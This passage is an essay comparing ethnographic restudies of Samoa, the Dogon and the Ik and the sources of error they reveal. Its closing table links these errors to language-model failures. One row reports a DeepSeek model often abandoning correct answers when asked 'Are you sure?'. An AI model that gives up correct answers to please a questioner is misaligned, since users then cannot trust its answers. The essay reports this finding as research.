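Fa'apua'a's 1988 answer seems the better evidence. Her 1987 answer may have meant that she had not had sex, as a former taupou could be expected to say, rather than that Mead had never asked. In 1988 Freeman wrote the questions, and his theory depended on a "yes". As with gratuitous concurrence, a "no" is stronger evidence when the questioner hopes for agreement.

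Mead's papers are better evidence still, because they don't depend on anyone's memory 60 years later. The anthropologist Martin Orans searched her field notes and found no information that came from Fa'apua'a. If Mead had believed the joke, she would also have had to conclude that a taupou slept with boys, but her notes describe the taupou's chastity the same way before and after the trip. Fa'apua'a's memory, by contrast, was unreliable. She recalled seeing Mead in Samoa in 1971, when she herself was living in Hawaii.

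The historian Peter Hempenstall, commenting on Shankman's article, agreed that Freeman had relied too heavily on the interviews but thought Shankman was too sure that nobody had hoaxed Mead. Fa'apua'a and Fofoa might have joked about other girls while denying anything about themselves. The Samoan anthropologist who conducted the second and third interviews believed Mead had been hoaxed, and he had heard Fa'apua'a's tone of voice. Shankman replied that Fa'apua'a had denied discussing other girls too, and that the interviewer's own notes contradicted parts of Freeman's story.

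Even if nobody hoaxed Mead, she may have been wrong about Samoan norms. Malama Meleisea and Penelope Schoeffel of the National University of Samoa, who also commented on the article, think her data on girls' sexual experience were probably accurate. But they think she was wrong to say that Samoans accepted such conduct, and that Freeman was equally wrong to insist that people behaved as Samoan values required. If they are right, premarital affairs were fairly common despite a norm against them, much as Malinowski found with affairs inside the Trobriand clan. Meleisea and Schoeffel add that Samoans prefer not to mention the gap between ideals and conduct, which would have made it hard for any outsider to learn about both.

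### Marcel Griaule and the Dogon

The French ethnologist Marcel Griaule studied the Dogon of Mali from 1931 until his death in 1956. His early work described masks, objects and daily life. The far more ambitious *Dieu d'eau* (1948) reported 32 conversations with a blind elder, Ogotemmêli, who explained house plans, farming, weaving and much else through a single creation story.

*Le renard pâle* (1965), which Griaule's colleague Germaine Dieterlen completed, contained a different and more elaborate creation story. It also reported that the Dogon knew the star Sirius has a companion invisible to the naked eye. Some popular writers concluded that visitors from space must have told them.

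The Dutch anthropologist Walter van Beek began fieldwork near Griaule's old base in 1979. In *Haunting Griaule* (2004), he recalls that he had planned to study how the Dogon survived in a harsh environment, not to criticize Griaule. After a stay of 15 months and eight shorter visits, he reported in *Dogon Restudied* (1991) that he could not find the system Griaule had described. His informants did not recognize either creation story or the "vital force" that Griaule had put at the center of Dogon sacrifice. Some elders asked whether the people who told such creation stories had been present at the creation.

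Van Beek does not think Griaule made the stories up. Griaule worked through interpreters, on visits of up to three months, with a few paid informants who came to know what interested him. He was also a powerful white man in a French colony. The Dogon value harmony and seldom contradict a superior, so someone who pressed them for deeper meanings was likely to get some.

When Griaule collected insect specimens, he expected the Dogon to have a name for every kind. They normally distinguish red dung beetles from black ones, but his informants gave him names for 24 sorts, including one that lived only in the dung of gray horses. Van Beek also asked for simple color terms and got a name for each of the roughly 400 colors on his chart. His informants later told him that the names were unnecessary but had been fun to invent.

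The Sirius story may have begun with a misunderstanding. One of Griaule's former interpreters told van Beek that the original informant had spoken of neighboring stars as different "generations". Griaule had studied astronomy in Paris and knew about the companion star, so van Beek suspects that Griaule read this knowledge into the informant's words. When van Beek asked Griaule's surviving informants, they disagreed about which star was meant, but all said they had learned about it from Griaule. An outsider who had met only these men might have taken their answers as confirmation.

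Other parts of the later creation story resemble the Bible. In one, a spirit dies tied to a tree with his arms outstretched and then comes back to life. One of the main informants had spent time at a Protestant mission in his youth. According to Politika, Griaule concentrated on societies he believed to be free of such influence, which may have made him slow to notice it.

Griaule's defenders argue that van Beek failed to find the system because it was secret. Dieterlen attributed the differences between the two creation stories to different levels of initiation. Griaule's daughter, the linguist Geneviève Calame-Griaule, replied in 1991 that van Beek had not followed the proper steps to acquire such knowledge, and that people may have suspected the authorities had sent him to check on their Muslim orthodoxy.

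Secrecy could explain the result only if it were very strict. Griaule estimated that about 15 percent of the Dogon had the deeper knowledge. If so, a random sample of 20 people would have only about a 4 percent chance of including none of them. Those who had the knowledge could have refused to talk, but the supposed secrets had been in print for decades. Even people from Griaule's circle told van Beek that they had never heard of Sirius as a double star.

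Other critics objected to van Beek's methods. The British anthropologist Mary Douglas wanted to know whom he had consulted, and whether they included specialists in medicine and sorcery. Rogier Bedaux, a colleague who had also worked in the Dogon area, pointed out that failing to find a belief after 50 years does not prove nobody held it earlier. But the anthropologist Jacky Bouju, who had spent ten years among the Dogon, counted 19 differences between van Beek's findings and Griaule's and confirmed 17 of them.

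It is still unclear how much of *Dieu d'eau* Ogotemmêli believed before he met Griaule. Douglas thought the book recorded the personal thinking of a brilliant man in conversation with an eager visitor. On that reading, the book could be a fair record of one Dogon man's philosophy and still be wrong about what the Dogon as a whole believed.

### Colin Turnbull and the Ik

The anthropologist Colin Turnbull worked among the Ik, in the mountains of northeastern Uganda, between 1964 and 1967. In *The Mountain People* (1972), he called them "the loveless people". As Sapiens recounts, he described small children left to starve and people who snatched food from the elderly. Turnbull concluded that scarcity had given the Ik a culture of selfishness, and he recommended that the authorities round them up and scatter them in groups of about ten so that the culture would disappear.

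The linguist Bernd Heine spent February and March 1983 among the Ik and published a critique in 1985. He argued that Turnbull knew little of the language and that some of his main informants belonged to another people, the Diding'a. Much of the book was so unlike what Heine saw that he sometimes felt he was "dealing with an entirely different people".

*Generosity among the Ik of Uganda* (Townsend, Aktipis and colleagues, 2020) is the fullest response. The anthropologist Cathryn Townsend lived among the Ik for much of 2016 and saw households share food, water and clothing every day. They shared food with her too. The Ik have a saying that it is good to share, and many believe that earth spirits punish those who don't.

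Turnbull's visit coincided with a famine in 1965 and 1966, which killed several children and elders he knew. Townsend and colleagues accept that he may have seen real selfishness, but attribute it to starvation. They note that some Irish people ate human flesh during the famine of the 1840s, yet nobody calls Irish culture cannibalistic. Food also runs short every dry season, when the Ik expect people to share more, so hunger alone does not explain what he saw. In the famine, many may have had nothing left to share or been too weak to help.

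The researchers also measured generosity with a Dictator Game, in which one person decides how to divide some money with someone else. They gave each of 120 adults 2,000 Ugandan shillings, about a day's wage, in 20 coins. The player could give any number of coins to another, unnamed member of the community. There were four groups of 30:

- Players who heard only the basic instructions gave 23.3 percent on average.
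- Players who heard that the recipient was in need gave 27.8 percent, according to a correction by Townsend, Aktipis and colleagues (2021). The difference from the first group was not statistically significant.
- Players who first answered questions about the spirits did not give significantly more than the first group either.
- Players who answered those questions and also heard that the recipient was in need did give significantly more.

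Overall, the players gave about 30 percent, although the most common gift was nothing. The average in 17 similar studies of other societies was 35.4 percent, and from those studies the researchers expected a new result to fall between 18.9 and 51.9 percent. The first group's 23.3 percent is near the bottom of this range. So the game is good evidence that the Ik are not extraordinarily selfish, but the range is so wide that a community could be much less generous than average and still fall within it.

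The players divided the coins in front of a researcher, so they were at least partly observed. The questions about spirits were also leading. One asked whether the spirits cause trouble for people who don't share, and 46 of 60 players said yes. But only 28 said yes when asked whether the spirits reward people who do share, so many players were willing to disagree.

A game played 50 years later cannot show what happened in the 1960s. Sharing may have collapsed and then recovered, as Townsend and colleagues think, or Turnbull may have overlooked some of it. The norm may also have survived even if people stopped following it, because a starving person can break a rule and still accept it. The Ik have had little chance to give their own account, as Townsend points out in Baylor University's *‘Selfish and Loveless’ Society in Uganda Really Is Not*.

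### How the errors arose

Having few informants does the most harm when they influence one another. Some of Griaule's informants consulted Ogotemmêli, and two of Griaule's interpreters later became informants. As with Chagnon's false names, more informants would not have helped if they had all learned the same answers. Freeman's claim that Mead was hoaxed was even weaker because it depended on one witness. Mead had many more informants, but data on what girls did could not show what other Samoans thought of it.

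An outsider who speaks the language badly depends on interpreters and may not notice when they simplify or add something. Townsend used an interpreter too, but the game needed only short instructions and some coins. A measure like this is useful for checking an interview because a mistranslated word is less likely to change the result.

Leading questions misled both Griaule and one of Mead's critics. Griaule asked who came to drink the blood of a sacrifice, assuming that somebody did. Fofoa's son suggested to Fa'apua'a that there had been joking. In both cases the questioner had a theory, and the question made it easy for the informant to agree.

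All these researchers, including the critics, had theories. Griaule wanted to show that Africans had philosophies equal to those of ancient Greece, a decent aim when many Europeans doubted it. Turnbull assumed that the Ik's culture explained their behavior. Categories from home can also mislead an outsider, as in the Truk censuses. A theory does less harm if the researcher also looks for evidence against it. Van Beek, for instance, expected Dogon religion to be mainly about surviving in a dry country, but reported that survival was a much smaller part of it.

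Turnbull's account of the Ik during a famine is the clearest case of an outsider mistaking a crisis for normal life. He could have asked the Ik how they treated one another in good years, though hungry people may have little patience for such questions. Returning after a good harvest would have been a better check.

### What a second visit can show

Suppose a second newcomer visits the café with two doors ten years after the first and finds customers using the left-hand door freely. The first newcomer may have imagined the ban, or the regulars may have dropped it. Checking the rest of the first newcomer's description would help to decide which. If the chess players still sit at the back and the baker's driver still comes at six, the café has not changed completely, and it becomes more likely that the first newcomer was wrong about the door.

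Van Beek could make this kind of check. Much of what other ethnographers had written about the Dogon in the 1930s was still accurate. Bouju, for example, could use a 1937 description of how the Dogon install a village's ritual leader, although he worked in a different village more than 40 years later. It would be odd if the ceremonies had survived but the beliefs that supposedly explained them had completely disappeared. But this is only indirect evidence, since a secret known to a few old men could be lost sooner than a public ceremony.

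Freeman's experience of Samoa was a weaker check on Mead's because he had worked on different islands, more than a decade later. Some of the differences between their accounts may therefore reflect real differences in Samoan life. Townsend and colleagues, however, deliberately compared the Ik under different conditions, because they wanted to know how people behaved when they had enough to eat.

The second observer also brings expectations and may have something to gain. Overturning a famous book attracts attention, though van Beek thought finding Griaule's myths would have been the greater achievement. Heine stayed only two months, and Townsend and colleagues played the game with whoever was in the village when Townsend arrived. A restudy is therefore most convincing when its results go against what the researcher expected, when others who know the community agree with them, or when records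 from the time of the first study support them.

### Similar failures in language models

Language models make some similar mistakes, though not necessarily for the same reasons. The table includes one more cause, mistaking common behavior for a norm, because it may have misled both Mead and Turnbull.

| Cause | Who made the mistake | Documented failure in language models |
|---|---|---|
| Few independent informants | Griaule, Freeman | Different models tend to make the same errors, as Strimling and colleagues found. |
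| Weak command of the language | Griaule; Turnbull, according to Heine | No clear case. In the study by Eriksson and colleagues, asking in the local language helped only modestly. |
| Leading questions | Griaule, Fofoa's son | In the experiment by Lachenmaier and colleagues, a DeepSeek model often abandoned correct answers when asked "Are you sure?" |
| A crisis taken for normal life | Turnbull | No known case. |
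| A theory brought along | Griaule, Freeman, Turnbull | In SCENE, models with a casual default often broke norms of formal address. |
| Common conduct taken for a norm | Turnbull; Mead, according to Meleisea and Schoeffel | In "Reading the Room", newcomers copied habits that nobody enforced. |
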